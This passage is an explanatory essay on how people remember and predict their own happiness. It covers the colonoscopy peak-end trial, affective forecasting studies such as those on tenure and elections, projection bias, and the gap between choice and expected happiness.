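The studies of films and colonoscopies rely largely on correlations, and a painful ending might coincide with other things that spoil a memory. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) changed the ending itself by randomly assigning 682 patients to a standard colonoscopy or a prolonged one, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what came before. The patients did not know which version they were getting.

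| | Standard | Prolonged |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Later rating of total discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight unpleasant experiences (8 is worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The differences in pain and memory were statistically significant, though the improvement in memory was modest. The difference in return visits, over a median of 5.3 years, was significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' previous colonoscopies, the reasons for the examination and whether it found anything abnormal. After that adjustment, the odds of returning were 41 per cent higher in the prolonged group (confidence interval 2 to 96 per cent). Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, reports the return rates as significantly higher without mentioning the adjustment.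 The trial is good evidence that a milder ending improves patients' memory of the procedure, but much weaker evidence that it makes them more likely to return.

The colonoscopy study supports the link between memory and choice in another way. Of the patients who later ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of eight experiences, 45 per cent returned, compared with 64 per cent of those who ranked it as the mildest. The pain patients reported during the procedure did not significantly predict whether they returned.

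The trial also complicates the peak-end rule, because patients' later ratings correlated more strongly with their average pain over the whole procedure (0.56) than with their peak pain (0.44) or their pain in the last three minutes (0.33). The correlation with duration was again weak, at 0.10. Patients' memories were therefore a reasonable guide to the average intensity of the pain but a very poor guide to its total amount.

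### Is a better memory worth some pain?

Kahneman came to describe the conflict as between two selves. The experiencing self is the person at each moment, who could answer "does it hurt?" The remembering self is the same person looking back, who answers "how was it?" and uses the answer to decide what to do next. In the cold-water experiment, the remembering self picked the long trial, though the experiencing self would have had an extra half minute of pain. People rarely notice the conflict because they have only the memory by the time they choose. Scientific American's *Colonoscopies Clarify Inner Workings of Minds* quotes Kahneman as calling the confusion of an experience with the memory of it "a compelling cognitive illusion".

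One could object that the students made no mistake. A memory can last for decades, so a better one may be worth half a minute of mild pain. Kahneman and colleagues answer that none of the students gave this reason. They conclude that the students liked one memory better and assumed they could safely rely on it. This is a good argument that the students weren't deliberately trading pain for a better memory, but they could still have ended up better off by luck.

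Kahneman can include this possibility without giving up on experience as the standard, because people do their remembering at particular moments, which can also be pleasant or unpleasant. As Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, he held that the pleasures and pains of remembering "must surely be counted". The record then has to include moments like the evenings when Ruth shows her pictures to friends. The long trial added about 194 units of pain. If recalling it were one point less unpleasant than recalling the short trial, a student would have to spend more than three minutes thinking about it to offset the added pain. Few people will think about a tub of cold water for that long, but a patient who dreads the next colonoscopy for weeks might easily do so. On a plain sum, Ruth's four hours at the beach total 8 and the safari drive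 totals 5, so three hours of fondly remembering the leopard, at +1, would make up the difference.

If we count memories this way, a memory matters for the feelings it produces later, and how someone remembers an episode has no special authority over how good it was. This reply won't satisfy someone who values having a good past to look back on, even if they rarely do.

People seem to care about what they will remember. Shardlow and colleagues describe an experiment in which people imagined waking up disoriented, unsure whether they had already been through ten painful events or still had one to come. When the story included permanent amnesia for the past events, most hoped they had already been through the ten. When the memories were about to return, people had no clear preference. In their own experiments, Shardlow and colleagues found that people gave more weight to the memory of a pain,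 relative to the pain itself, when the pain was in the past than when it was in the future. Individuals differed widely, and all the cases were imagined.

A shift of that kind would help to explain a dilemma about consent that Kahneman and colleagues raise. They assume that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory. Yet their results imply that patients who had tried both versions of a procedure would usually choose the longer one. People normally regard a choice based on personal experience as better informed than one based on a description. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, treats this as a moral problem for doctors, who can make patients judge the whole episode less bad by causing them more pain.

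Armitage argues that doctors should not prolong a procedure for this purpose without telling the patient, since most patients would consider the added pain important. Telling them might eliminate the effect, but the 2003 trial did not test this. The main benefit he cites is patients returning for tests that could save their lives. That would be a much stronger reason than a more pleasant memory, but it depends on the trial's least certain result.

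### Longer and more varied episodes

The basic laboratory findings on the peak-end rule look secure. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from research on the rule. The peak and end of an experience together correlated at 0.58 with people's later evaluations, while duration had essentially no effect. *Affective integration in climate change communication* (2026) reports that later experiments have found peak or end effects with pictures, smells and demanding memory tasks.

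The meta-analysis also found that the plain average of all moments predicted evaluations about as well as peak and end did. The two predictors are hard to tell apart because people whose week was better overall usually also had a higher peak and a better end. *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* cites a demonstration that the two rules can coincide under certain conditions. A high correlation between the peak-end rule and people's evaluations is therefore weak evidence that they ignore everything else. The better test is whether peak and end improve the prediction once the average is known.

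Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, ran this test on 1,889 people who reported how happy they felt several times a day for four weeks. The average of these reports explained 46 per cent of the variation in how strongly people later agreed with the statement "In general, I feel happy". Adding each person's happiest and last reports raised this to 48 per cent. The researchers also tested the best and last days and weeks, and two other questions, one of which asked people to estimate their own average. Ten of the 18 peak and end effects were statistically significant, but adding the peak and end together always raised the share of variation explained by less than three percentage points.

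The participants made a larger error about the overall level of their feelings. They remembered being happier, more anxious and more stressed than they had reported at the time. Someone could therefore correctly remember having a better month than a friend and still be wrong about how good it was.

The rule does even worse for whole days. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) describes research using the day reconstruction method in three national samples, in which the time-weighted average of people's feelings best predicted how they judged a day. They largely ignored how the day ended. The results for journeys are mixed. *Which Moments Matter?* (2026) found that a rule based on the worst moment and the end best predicted how passengers evaluated trips on public transport, but it cites an earlier study in which time-weighted averages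 did better.

Two features of ordinary life may explain the difference. The classic experiments used short episodes that were either pleasant or unpleasant throughout, and Kahneman and colleagues warned that the pattern might be specific to such cases. A day usually contains both kinds of feeling, mostly mild. Ganzach and Yaor (2019), in *The Retrospective Evaluation of Positive and Negative Affect*, propose that in mixed episodes the peak has more influence on how bad people later say the episode was, and the end has more influence on how good they say it was, because bad moments are easier to remember. The time since the event may also matter. *End-of-visit experience* cites evidence that the influence of peak and end fades somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event, when people start to rely more on their general knowledge of what such events are like.

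The peak-end rule and a time-weighted average rank Ruth's holidays differently. Her drive had three hours at −1 and a last hour at +8, so the peak-end rule gives it 8, against 2 for the beach. A time-weighted average gives the drive only 1.25, so she should remember the beach as slightly better. If she judges her holidays as people in those national samples judged their days, her memory will point her towards the beach, which she enjoyed more.

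A time-weighted average would be a poor guide to how long a holiday to book because, like the peak-end rule, it gives two weeks at the beach the same score as one. People who judge their days by such an average do take account of how long each part lasts, since three boring hours count three times as much as one exciting hour. But every day is 24 hours long, so studies of days cannot show whether people neglect the length of the whole experience. Neglecting duration could be a serious error where brief, intense pleasures come with long stretches of mild misery, and *Back to Bentham* suggests that it may be part of the reason some addicts do not regret their addiction. Fredrickson and Kahneman raise the case of prisoners who gradually adapt to prison life. If these prisoners' memories depend heavily on how their time in prison ended and little on how many years it lasted, a longer sentence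 might leave them with a better impression of prison than a shorter one.

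## How well do people predict what they will enjoy?

Ruth can consult her memory of her first safari, which may be biased, before booking a second. But someone deciding whether to marry, emigrate or train as a surgeon usually has no earlier experience to remember and has to imagine how life would feel afterwards. Psychologists call this affective forecasting, and they call the resulting estimate predicted utility.

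According to the review *Affective forecasting* (Happier Lives Institute, 2022), people generally predict very accurately whether an event will make them feel good or bad. They are worse at predicting how strongly they will feel and for how long, and they tend to overestimate both, an error known as the impact bias. It can distort choices even when every option is pleasant, because people still have to judge how good each one will be. For example, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) point out that buyers who overestimate the pleasure of a new car might be better off spending the money on something else.

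### Tenure and an election

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin to imagine getting tenure, a permanent post, and to imagine being refused it. The professors predicted how happy they would be in general, from 1 to 7, at various times over the ten years after each decision. The researchers compared these predictions with the happiness of 67 people the university had already considered for tenure, 47 of whom had got it.

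| | Tenured, years 1–5 | Refused, years 1–5 | Tenured, years 6–10 | Refused, years 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted happiness | 5.90 | 3.42 | 5.65 | 4.97 |
| Reported happiness | 5.24 | 4.71 | 5.82 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years. The actual difference was about 0.5 and not statistically significant. They realised that the disappointment would fade, and their predictions for the later years were about right, but it faded sooner than they expected.

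This often-cited study is small. Only seven respondents had been refused tenure in the previous five years, too few to rule out a real difference in happiness. The predictions and the reports also came from different people. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that those who most dreaded refusal may have worked hardest to avoid it, so those refused may have been the ones who minded least.

To avoid this problem, they followed a single group through the 1994 election for governor of Texas, in which George W. Bush defeated Ann Richards. They questioned 57 voters outside a polling station and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Before the result, Richards's supporters rated their general happiness at 5.00 and expected it to be 4.07 a month after a defeat. When the month had passed, they rated it at 5.33. Bush's supporters expected 4.90 after a win and reported 4.40, a difference that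 could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

Richards's supporters also raised their rating of how good a governor Bush would be from 2.93 to 3.60, although he had not yet taken office and they had expected their opinion to stay the same. Gilbert and colleagues attribute such changes to a "psychological immune system", the set of habits by which people excuse, reinterpret and explain away bad news. It works best when people don't notice it, so they fail to allow for it when they predict their feelings.

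In a laboratory test of this idea, the researchers told students that they had the worst of three personality types. They told some that a computer program had made the classification and others that a team of skilled clinicians had. The computer's classification should be easier to dismiss. Across this and two similar experiments, people predicted that their distress would last equally long whether or not the bad news would be easy to explain away.

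The theory would also explain why people mispredict bad events more than good ones. In another of the studies, students without a partner predicted quite accurately how happy they would be in a relationship. But students who had never been through a breakup expected to rate their happiness at 3.89 two months after one, while those who had recently broken up rated theirs at 5.42. Gilbert and colleagues note that the bad events may have seemed more extreme than the good ones, which could also explain the asymmetry.

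### Choosing while hungry

People have far more practice at being hungry than at being refused tenure, so they should find it easier to predict how hunger will change what they want. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people foresee the direction of such changes but underestimate their size. In the simplest version of their model,

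predicted utility = (1 − a) × utility in the future state + a × utility in the present state.

The number a lies between 0 and 1. The person predicts correctly when a is 0, and assumes that future tastes will be the same as present ones when a is 1.

Suppose a woman who has skipped lunch is buying a dish to eat after dinner that evening. The dish is worth 10 to her when she is hungry and 4 when she is full, and a = 0.5. She predicts that it will be worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, so she buys it at a price of 6, expecting to gain 1. But it is worth only 4 to her when she eats it, so she loses 2. If she instead shops after a large lunch for a meal she will eat when hungry, she again predicts 7, and she turns down a dish priced at 8 that would have been worth 10 to her.

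These two mistakes do not necessarily cancel out. Someone who spends a month wondering whether to buy a rowing machine has many chances to buy it, and will probably buy it on a day when exercise seems unusually appealing. Returning it is harder than buying it. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that projection bias leads people, on average, to buy too many durable goods.

Their strongest evidence is an experiment by Read and Van Leeuwen (1998), who asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. The workers chose either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and would receive the snack at one of those two times. The table shows the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar or crisps, over an apple or a banana.

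| | Will be hungry when the snack arrives | Will be full when the snack arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The workers made some allowance for how hungry they would be, since more of them chose an unhealthy snack for the late afternoon. But their choices also depended on how hungry they were when they chose, although that hunger would not affect what they wanted a week later.

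Loewenstein and colleagues assume that the workers whose present and future states matched chose what people really want in that state. On that assumption, the table allows a rough estimate of a. Being hungry rather than full raises the share choosing an unhealthy snack from 26% to 78%, a difference of 52 points. Among hungry workers choosing for a time when they would be full, the share was 16 points too high, which makes a about 0.3 (16/52). Among full workers choosing for a time when they would be hungry, it was 22 points too low, which makes a about 0.4 (22/52). These estimates are only illustrative, because the table reports percentages of people, not amounts of utility. The experiment shows that a passing state can affect a decision about another time, but it didn't measure how much anyone enjoyed the snack.

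### Comparing options and choosing several at once

Shoppers often compare several options but then live with only one. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among people who saw only one, those shown the intact dictionary offered more. A torn cover is obviously a defect, but few people know whether 20,000 entries is a lot without something to compare it with.

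Psychologists call these two conditions joint and separate evaluation. In this case joint evaluation probably leads to the better purchase, since the extra entries will be useful whether or not the owner remembers the smaller dictionary. Joint evaluation misleads people when a difference is easy to see in the shop but hard to notice afterwards. Two televisions might differ visibly in brightness side by side, but the buyer will see only one of them at home.

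In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) tested whether people choose badly for this reason. They offered some people a choice between recalling a failure in their lives while eating a large chocolate and recalling a success while eating a small one. Most chose the failure and the large chocolate. But when the researchers assigned other people to one of the two tasks, those who recalled a success were happier. The difference in size is easy to see when choosing between the chocolates, but people eating the small one have no larger one in front of them to compare it with.

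The Happier Lives Institute describes a similar error among students about to be randomly assigned to a dormitory for three years. They expected the buildings' physical features, which varied a great deal, to affect their happiness more than social life there, which varied less. Yet when the researchers asked them directly, the same students said social features mattered more.

People also tend to choose too much variety when they choose several things at once. In *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, Simonson (1990) let students choose a snack for each of three weekly classes. When they chose all three in advance, 64 per cent picked three different snacks, compared with 9 per cent when they chose one each week.

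Read and Loewenstein (1995) named this pattern in *Diversification Bias* and proposed two explanations. When people plan ahead, they may mentally shrink the time between occasions and so expect to get tired of their favourite, although a week is long enough to want it again. They may also follow a simple rule that things chosen together should be varied. Some variety is reasonable when people don't know what they will want. But if Ruth books seven different outings for seven mornings, she may find by Wednesday that she would rather go back to the waterhole.

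### Adaptation and attention

Predictions about life over several years can be wrong for two reasons that are easy to confuse. People may underestimate adaptation, the fading of a feeling as they get used to a change. They may also exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, a tendency called the focusing illusion. In the second case, the feeling can be as strong as ever when they think about the change, but they think about it less often than they expected.

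A study by Schkade and Kahneman (1998), summarised by the Happier Lives Institute, shows the second error fairly clearly. People in California and the American Midwest reported almost the same life satisfaction, about 2.8 on a scale from −5 to +5, but people in both regions predicted that Californians would be about 0.6 points more satisfied. Californians were more satisfied with their weather, so they had not simply got used to the sunshine and stopped liking it. But the weather mattered much less to their life satisfaction than it seemed to when people compared the two regions.

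Underestimating adaptation could do the most harm when people choose between options whose enjoyment fades at very different rates. Frey and Stutzer (2005), in *Mispredicting Utility and the Political Process*, argue that people adapt strongly to income and status but much less to friendship, autonomy and absorbing work. They cite an estimate that about 60 per cent of the benefit of a lasting rise in a person's position in the income distribution disappears over time. Meeting a good friend, by contrast, remains enjoyable each time. People who overlook adaptation in both cases will overestimate the benefit of income more than that of friendship, and may give up too many evenings with friends to earn more.

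Frey and Stutzer doubt that people learn quickly from such mistakes, partly because people's memories can come to resemble their predictions. In surveys they cite, people who went on a trip to Europe, a Thanksgiving holiday or a bicycle tour enjoyed it less than they had predicted, but afterwards remembered enjoying it about as much as predicted. As a simple remedy, one of the two economists arranged the next meeting with his friends while he was still with them and could feel how much he was enjoying himself. He saw them more often and enjoyed the meetings just as much.

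However, people sometimes overestimate how much they will adapt. Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as a possible exception to their theory. People seem to predict that they will get used to it, but they tend to become more irritated.

The tenure study compared different people, and the election study lasted only a month. In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) used a panel survey to follow the same people over five years. They looked at people who had been widowed, lost a job, become disabled, married, separated or divorced. In the first interview after the event, these people predicted how satisfied they would be with their lives in five years. Odermatt and Stutzer compared the predictions with the satisfaction the same people reported five years later.

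The researchers found systematic errors in people's predictions. After widowhood, unemployment, disability and marriage, the errors seemed to come at least partly from adaptation that people had not foreseen. The researchers don't draw this conclusion for separation or divorce. People made these predictions after the event had happened to them, so ignorance of the event itself can't be the whole explanation. The comparison still relies on life satisfaction, and some people may have changed how they used the scale over five years.

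### How much of the bias comes from the question?

In the usual forecasting study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be in general. Later they ask the same people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues suspected that people misunderstand the first question. People who have just imagined losing an election may think the researcher wants to know how they will feel about losing it.

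Levine and colleagues tested this on 394 students before and after the 2008 presidential election. Three weeks beforehand, they asked some of the students how happy they would feel in general if Barack Obama won, and others how happy they would feel about his winning. The wording made almost no difference to their predictions. On a scale from 1 to 9, Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 on the general question and 7.50 on the specific one, while supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted 3.01 and 3.06.

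After Obama won, students' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Those asked about their happiness in general reported milder feelings than they had predicted, which is the usual impact bias. Among those asked about their happiness with the result, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 for students asked about the result, but only 0.30 for those asked about their happiness in general.

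In a separate study, the researchers asked people how they had understood the general question. Three quarters said they took it to mean how happy they would feel when they thought about the election, rather than for most of the day.

An experiment with exam grades tested whether a clearer question would make students' predictions more accurate. Before answering the usual question about their general happiness, some students were asked how they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students who then got a lower grade than they expected, the average gap between predicted and actual happiness was 0.63 points, compared with 1.94 for those who got only the usual question. The extra questions therefore removed about two thirds of the bias, but the rest was still statistically significant.

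Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 earlier studies. When researchers waited before asking people how they felt in general, people had overestimated their reactions by 0.80 standard deviations on average. When researchers asked how people felt about the event itself, the average overestimate was 0.37 standard deviations after a delay, and there was none immediately after the event.

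Two of the psychologists behind the original research replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2013) that this analysis had left out contradictory studies, misclassified others and combined conditions designed to have opposite effects. They concluded that the claim failed once these errors were corrected. Their recalculation raised the average for specific questions to 0.53 after a delay and 0.50 immediately after the event.

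Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, rejected much of the recoding. They also ran a new experiment to test Wilson and Gilbert's claim that people who report their feelings after a few unrelated questions, or a couple of minutes, are obviously still thinking about the event. They found that even a brief distraction was enough to produce an impact bias. One group predicted how bad they would feel after reading an article about a child's death, and their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers who reported their feelings at once averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. Those who first answered questions about how well written and engaging the article was averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

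The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much events affect their general happiness, but argue that the usual method exaggerates the error. They are probably right about the method, since they reduced the bias just by making the question clearer. The professors in the tenure study also predicted their happiness "in general". If some of them were instead describing how they would feel about being refused tenure, the expected difference of 2.5 points is too large.

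For many decisions, however, the remaining error is the important one, because total utility includes all the moments when a person is thinking about something else. A voter might know exactly how a defeat will feel whenever she thinks about it and still greatly overestimate how much it will worsen her month, because she imagines thinking about it all day. Levine's findings are more reassuring about choices such as whether to go to a concert, where the experience holds a person's attention.

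Later preliminary findings by Levine and Lench, a member of the same team, also suggest that people overestimate how often and how long they will feel an emotion, but predict its intensity far more accurately. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes these findings.

### Why evolution might separate the two utilities

The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson argue in *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities* (2011) that this persistent error in predicting enjoyment might have helped our ancestors leave more descendants. Their model assumes that pleasure can only get so intense and that people can't detect very small differences in it.

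Adaptation can make pleasure a more precise guide to the choices a person faces. A forager might feel pleasure on a scale from 0 to 10 and notice only differences of at least one point. If that scale has to cover every harvest from 0 to 100 nuts a day, each point stands for ten nuts, and she can't feel the difference between a tree that yields 62 nuts and one that yields 68. But when her feelings adjust to a season in which harvests range from 60 to 70, a harvest of 60 feels like 0 and one of 70 feels like 10. Each point then stands for one nut, so she can easily tell which tree is better.

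But it also weakens her reason to prepare for the future. Suppose that clearing some ground this year would raise next year's harvests from 20–30 nuts a day to 60–70. Her feelings will adjust, so an average day will give her 5 points of pleasure whether or not she does the work. If she foresaw this and cared only about pleasure, she wouldn't clear the ground, and her children would have less to eat. A forager who judged next year's harvest by this year's feelings would expect 65 nuts a day to be wonderful, so she would do the work.

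Robson and Samuelson conclude that natural selection could favour an experienced utility that adapts and a decision utility that doesn't account for the adaptation. On this view, people keep working for lasting gains in happiness that they mostly don't get, and this effort helped their ancestors raise children more successfully.

The model shows that such a separation could be useful, but not that it evolved for this reason. It fits the newly married and the assistant professors much better than the office workers, whose hunger when they chose gave them no useful information about the following week. It also depends on the forager caring only about her own pleasure. If she also wanted her children to be well fed for their own sake, she could predict her feelings perfectly and still clear the ground.

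## Do people ever knowingly choose what makes them less happy?

An observer who noticed only that the forager's work made her no happier could easily conclude that she had misjudged how it would make her feel, even if she had done it for her children.

Suppose three people spent Saturday evening at a casino, and all three would have enjoyed staying home more. Dan expected to have fun and didn't. Maria expected to be bored, but her brother had just got divorced and asked her to come along. Leo stopped enjoying the slot machines years ago and knows it, but he passed the casino on his way home, saw the lights and went in. Dan wrongly predicted how much he would enjoy it, Maria had a goal other than her own happiness, and Leo felt an urge to do something he no longer enjoyed.

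These causes have different implications for welfare. Dan would have stayed at home if he had known how the evening would go, so he did badly by his own standard, and better information would help him. Maria already had the information. Like the woman who nursed her dying father, she gave up some pleasure for something she cares about more, so keeping her at home would benefit her only if pleasure is all that counts. Leo wasn't misinformed either, but he might be grateful to anyone who kept him out of the casino. A different route home would help him, as would a casino that lets gamblers ban themselves.

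### What people would choose and what would make them happier

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, looked for people like Maria. They described pairs of options to 2,699 Americans: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative telephone sample and students at Cornell University. They asked most participants both which option they would choose and which would make them happier. If the two answers differ, a wrong forecast can't easily explain why, because both rest on the same beliefs about how each option would turn out.

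Benjamin and colleagues wrote 13 scenarios. In one, people choose between a job that pays $80,000 and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and an otherwise identical job that pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows only six. In another, someone has promised to attend a close friend's birthday dinner and then wins front-row seats for their favourite musician's concert the same evening.

On average, the two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time. The table shows how often they disagreed in five of the scenarios put to the Cornell students, leaving out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

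| Option A or option B | Would choose A, but expect to be happier with B | Would choose B, but expect to be happier with A |
|---|---|---|
| A boring internship that helps their career, or an interesting one that doesn't | 35% | 3% |
| More pay, or more sleep | 23% | 1% |
| A highly selective but isolated college, or a less selective one with a good social life | 22% | 3% |
| The friend's birthday, or the concert | 15% | 7% |
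| An orange, or an apple | 3% | 2% |

If people were answering carelessly, the disagreements should run about equally in both directions. They do in the fruit scenario, which the economists included as a check on their method because little except enjoyment was at stake, but in the other four they run mostly one way. The Denver patients and the telephone sample gave conflicting answers about pay and sleep less often (13 and 8 per cent of the time), but their conflicts nearly always ran in the same direction as the students'. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured the money more when asked what they would choose than when asked what would make them happier.

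Asking one person both questions might suggest that the answers ought to differ, so the researchers asked some people only one. The average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 10.8 percentage points when people answered both questions and 7.4 when they answered one. Asking both questions therefore probably exaggerated the disagreement but didn't create it.

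A single scenario can also understate how many people would give up some happiness for another goal, because the trade-off it offers may not suit them. Some Denver patients imagined being a painter who could either earn $40,000 and become famous after death, or earn more and leave no legacy. They answered at three levels of the higher income. At any one level, about 12 per cent gave conflicting answers. Among those who responded consistently to the rising income, 22 per cent gave conflicting answers at one or more levels.

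### What else people were choosing

To find out what people wanted besides happiness, the researchers had the Cornell students compare the options on 11 other aspects of life, such as health, romance and control over their lives. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in choices. The other 11 aspects accounted for 21 per cent on their own, and adding them to happiness raised the total only to 41 per cent.

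After accounting for expected happiness, a sense of purpose had the largest effect of the other aspects, followed by control over one's life, family happiness and social status. A one-point rise in expected happiness, on a seven-point scale, went with a rise of 0.46 points on a six-point scale of how firmly students would choose an option, compared with 0.12 points for purpose. Benjamin and colleagues think their method probably exaggerates the effect of happiness, because it would attribute to happiness the effect of anything they didn't measure that both pleases people and matters to them for its own sake.

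The other aspects mattered more in decisions that students considered important. Including them raised the share of variation explained from 24 to 37 per cent for the internships, but only from 56 to 58 per cent for the apple and the orange. Most everyday choices are probably more like the choice between fruits. For those, it may be reasonable to assume that people choose what they expect to enjoy, but that assumption is least accurate for careers and education, where a mistake would do the most harm.

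The students mostly stood by their answers. Only 7 per cent said any conflict between their choices and their expected happiness was a mistake, though 23 per cent thought they would regret it. Many said they were weighing their own happiness against that of family and friends, or a brief pleasure against long-term success.

Psychologists have read similar results differently. Christopher Hsee, who ran the experiment with the music dictionaries, attributes such conflicts to "lay rationalism", a habit of giving too much weight to things that seem like solid reasons, such as a salary, and too little to how an option will feel. On this view, the student who takes the boring internship has made a mistake even though she correctly predicted how she would feel. The survey can't rule this out, because a student influenced by lay rationalism would also deny having made a mistake. But calling her choice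 a mistake assumes that she should have chosen whatever would make her feel best. If she wants a career for its own sake, or wants to support her parents, she has given weight to something that matters to her.

In a pilot study, students were asked whether they would rather have been born in 1950 or 1990, and which would have made them happier. Most answered 1990 to both. Among the rest, more students chose 1990 but expected to be happier if born in 1950 than chose 1950 but expected to be happier if born in 1990.

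### Medical students and their residencies

People who say they would take the boring internship don't have to take it. The same team therefore studied a real decision in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin et al., 2014). Most American medical graduates enter a residency, three to seven years of training in a specialty. They rank the programmes that interviewed them, the programmes rank the students, and an algorithm matches the two. Its designers built it so that students do best by ranking programmes honestly, and students typically think about their rankings for months.

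The economists surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools after the deadline for submitting rankings but before anyone knew the result. The students reported their top four programmes and rated each from 1 to 100 on nine features, including its prestige and the social life they expected. They also predicted how happy they would feel on a typical day there, how satisfied they would be with their lives, and where the residency would put them on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best.

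The table shows how strongly four of the features predicted a programme's position in the submitted rankings and in the rankings the economists made from each kind of expected well-being.

| Feature | Submitted ranking | Expected happiness | Expected life satisfaction | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Career prospects | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
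| Appeal to the student's partner | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The ratio of two numbers in a column gives a trade-off, which economists call a marginal rate of substitution. In the submitted rankings, ten extra points of prestige made up for a loss of about 16 points of social life (2.5/1.6 × 10). They made up for a loss of only about three points of social life when the measure was expected life satisfaction, and for none when it was expected happiness. A hospital that used happiness surveys to value its reputation among trainees would conclude that it was worth nothing to them, although they gave up a good deal for it.

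The happiness students expected after residency doesn't explain the gap. To test whether students were accepting an unhappy residency in return for a happier career, the economists also asked about expected happiness in the first ten years of work, in the rest of the career and after retirement. They combined these answers with expected happiness during the residency, using the weights that best predicted students' actual rankings. In the combined measure, prestige still counted for little (0.3) and social life for a lot (2.6).

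The partner's preferences are the clearest case of a goal besides the student's own happiness. Prestige is more ambiguous, because some students may value it for itself and others may overrate it in the way Hsee describes. The sample was small and the setting unusual, so the exact trade-offs may not apply elsewhere. But the main result is probably not an artefact of the survey. Students who had just submitted a ranking would be inclined to give well-being ratings that justified it, which would make the two agree more. Excluding the 17 per cent who said their submitted ranking wasn't their true order of preference also didn't change the conclusion.

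Despite these differences, when students expected to be more satisfied at one of two programmes, they had ranked that programme higher 77 per cent of the time. If one programme offers both more prestige and a better social life, it will come out ahead whichever of the two matters more. Choice and expected satisfaction differ only when a student has to trade prestige against social life. High agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that people want only happiness.

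### Wanting without liking

Unlike Maria and the medical students, Leo could not explain what he gained by giving up some happiness, which is puzzling if people want things only because they expect to like them. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) defends the theory that the brain produces wanting and liking separately. On this theory, brain systems that use the chemical dopamine drive people to seek drugs and other rewards but don't produce the pleasure of consuming them. Drugs make these systems lastingly oversensitive in some vulnerable people, who then want the drug more and more without liking it any more.

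Robinson and Berridge put this kind of "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from the ordinary kind. When Maria wants to keep her brother company, she has a conscious goal. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that "wanting" is an urge that need not have one. Cues such as the casino's lights trigger it. According to *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, its strength depends both on what a person has learned to associate with the cue and on the state of their dopamine systems at the time. The same lights could therefore leave Leo indifferent on Friday and draw him in on Saturday.

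Some of the evidence comes from rats, which lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do. Berridge and Robinson removed nearly all the dopamine from the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if not fed, but they still licked their lips as much as ever when sugar reached their tongues.

Experiments on people have had similar results. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes studies in which researchers blocked dopamine receptors with drugs or used diet to reduce dopamine release. Participants rated the pleasure of food, cocaine or heroin as highly as before, but reported less desire for more. Stimulating the dopamine system increases wanting but not liking.

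These findings show that wanting and liking can separate, but not how often they do in daily life. The same review argues that people normally want things because they find them rewarding, and that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine or conditions such as addiction. *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”* notes that even regular use of recreational drugs, including alcohol, raises no serious concerns for the vast majority of users. Robinson and Berridge discuss whether their theory also covers behavioural addictions such as Leo's, but gambling doesn't put a drug into the brain, so the evidence from cocaine doesn't automatically apply to it.

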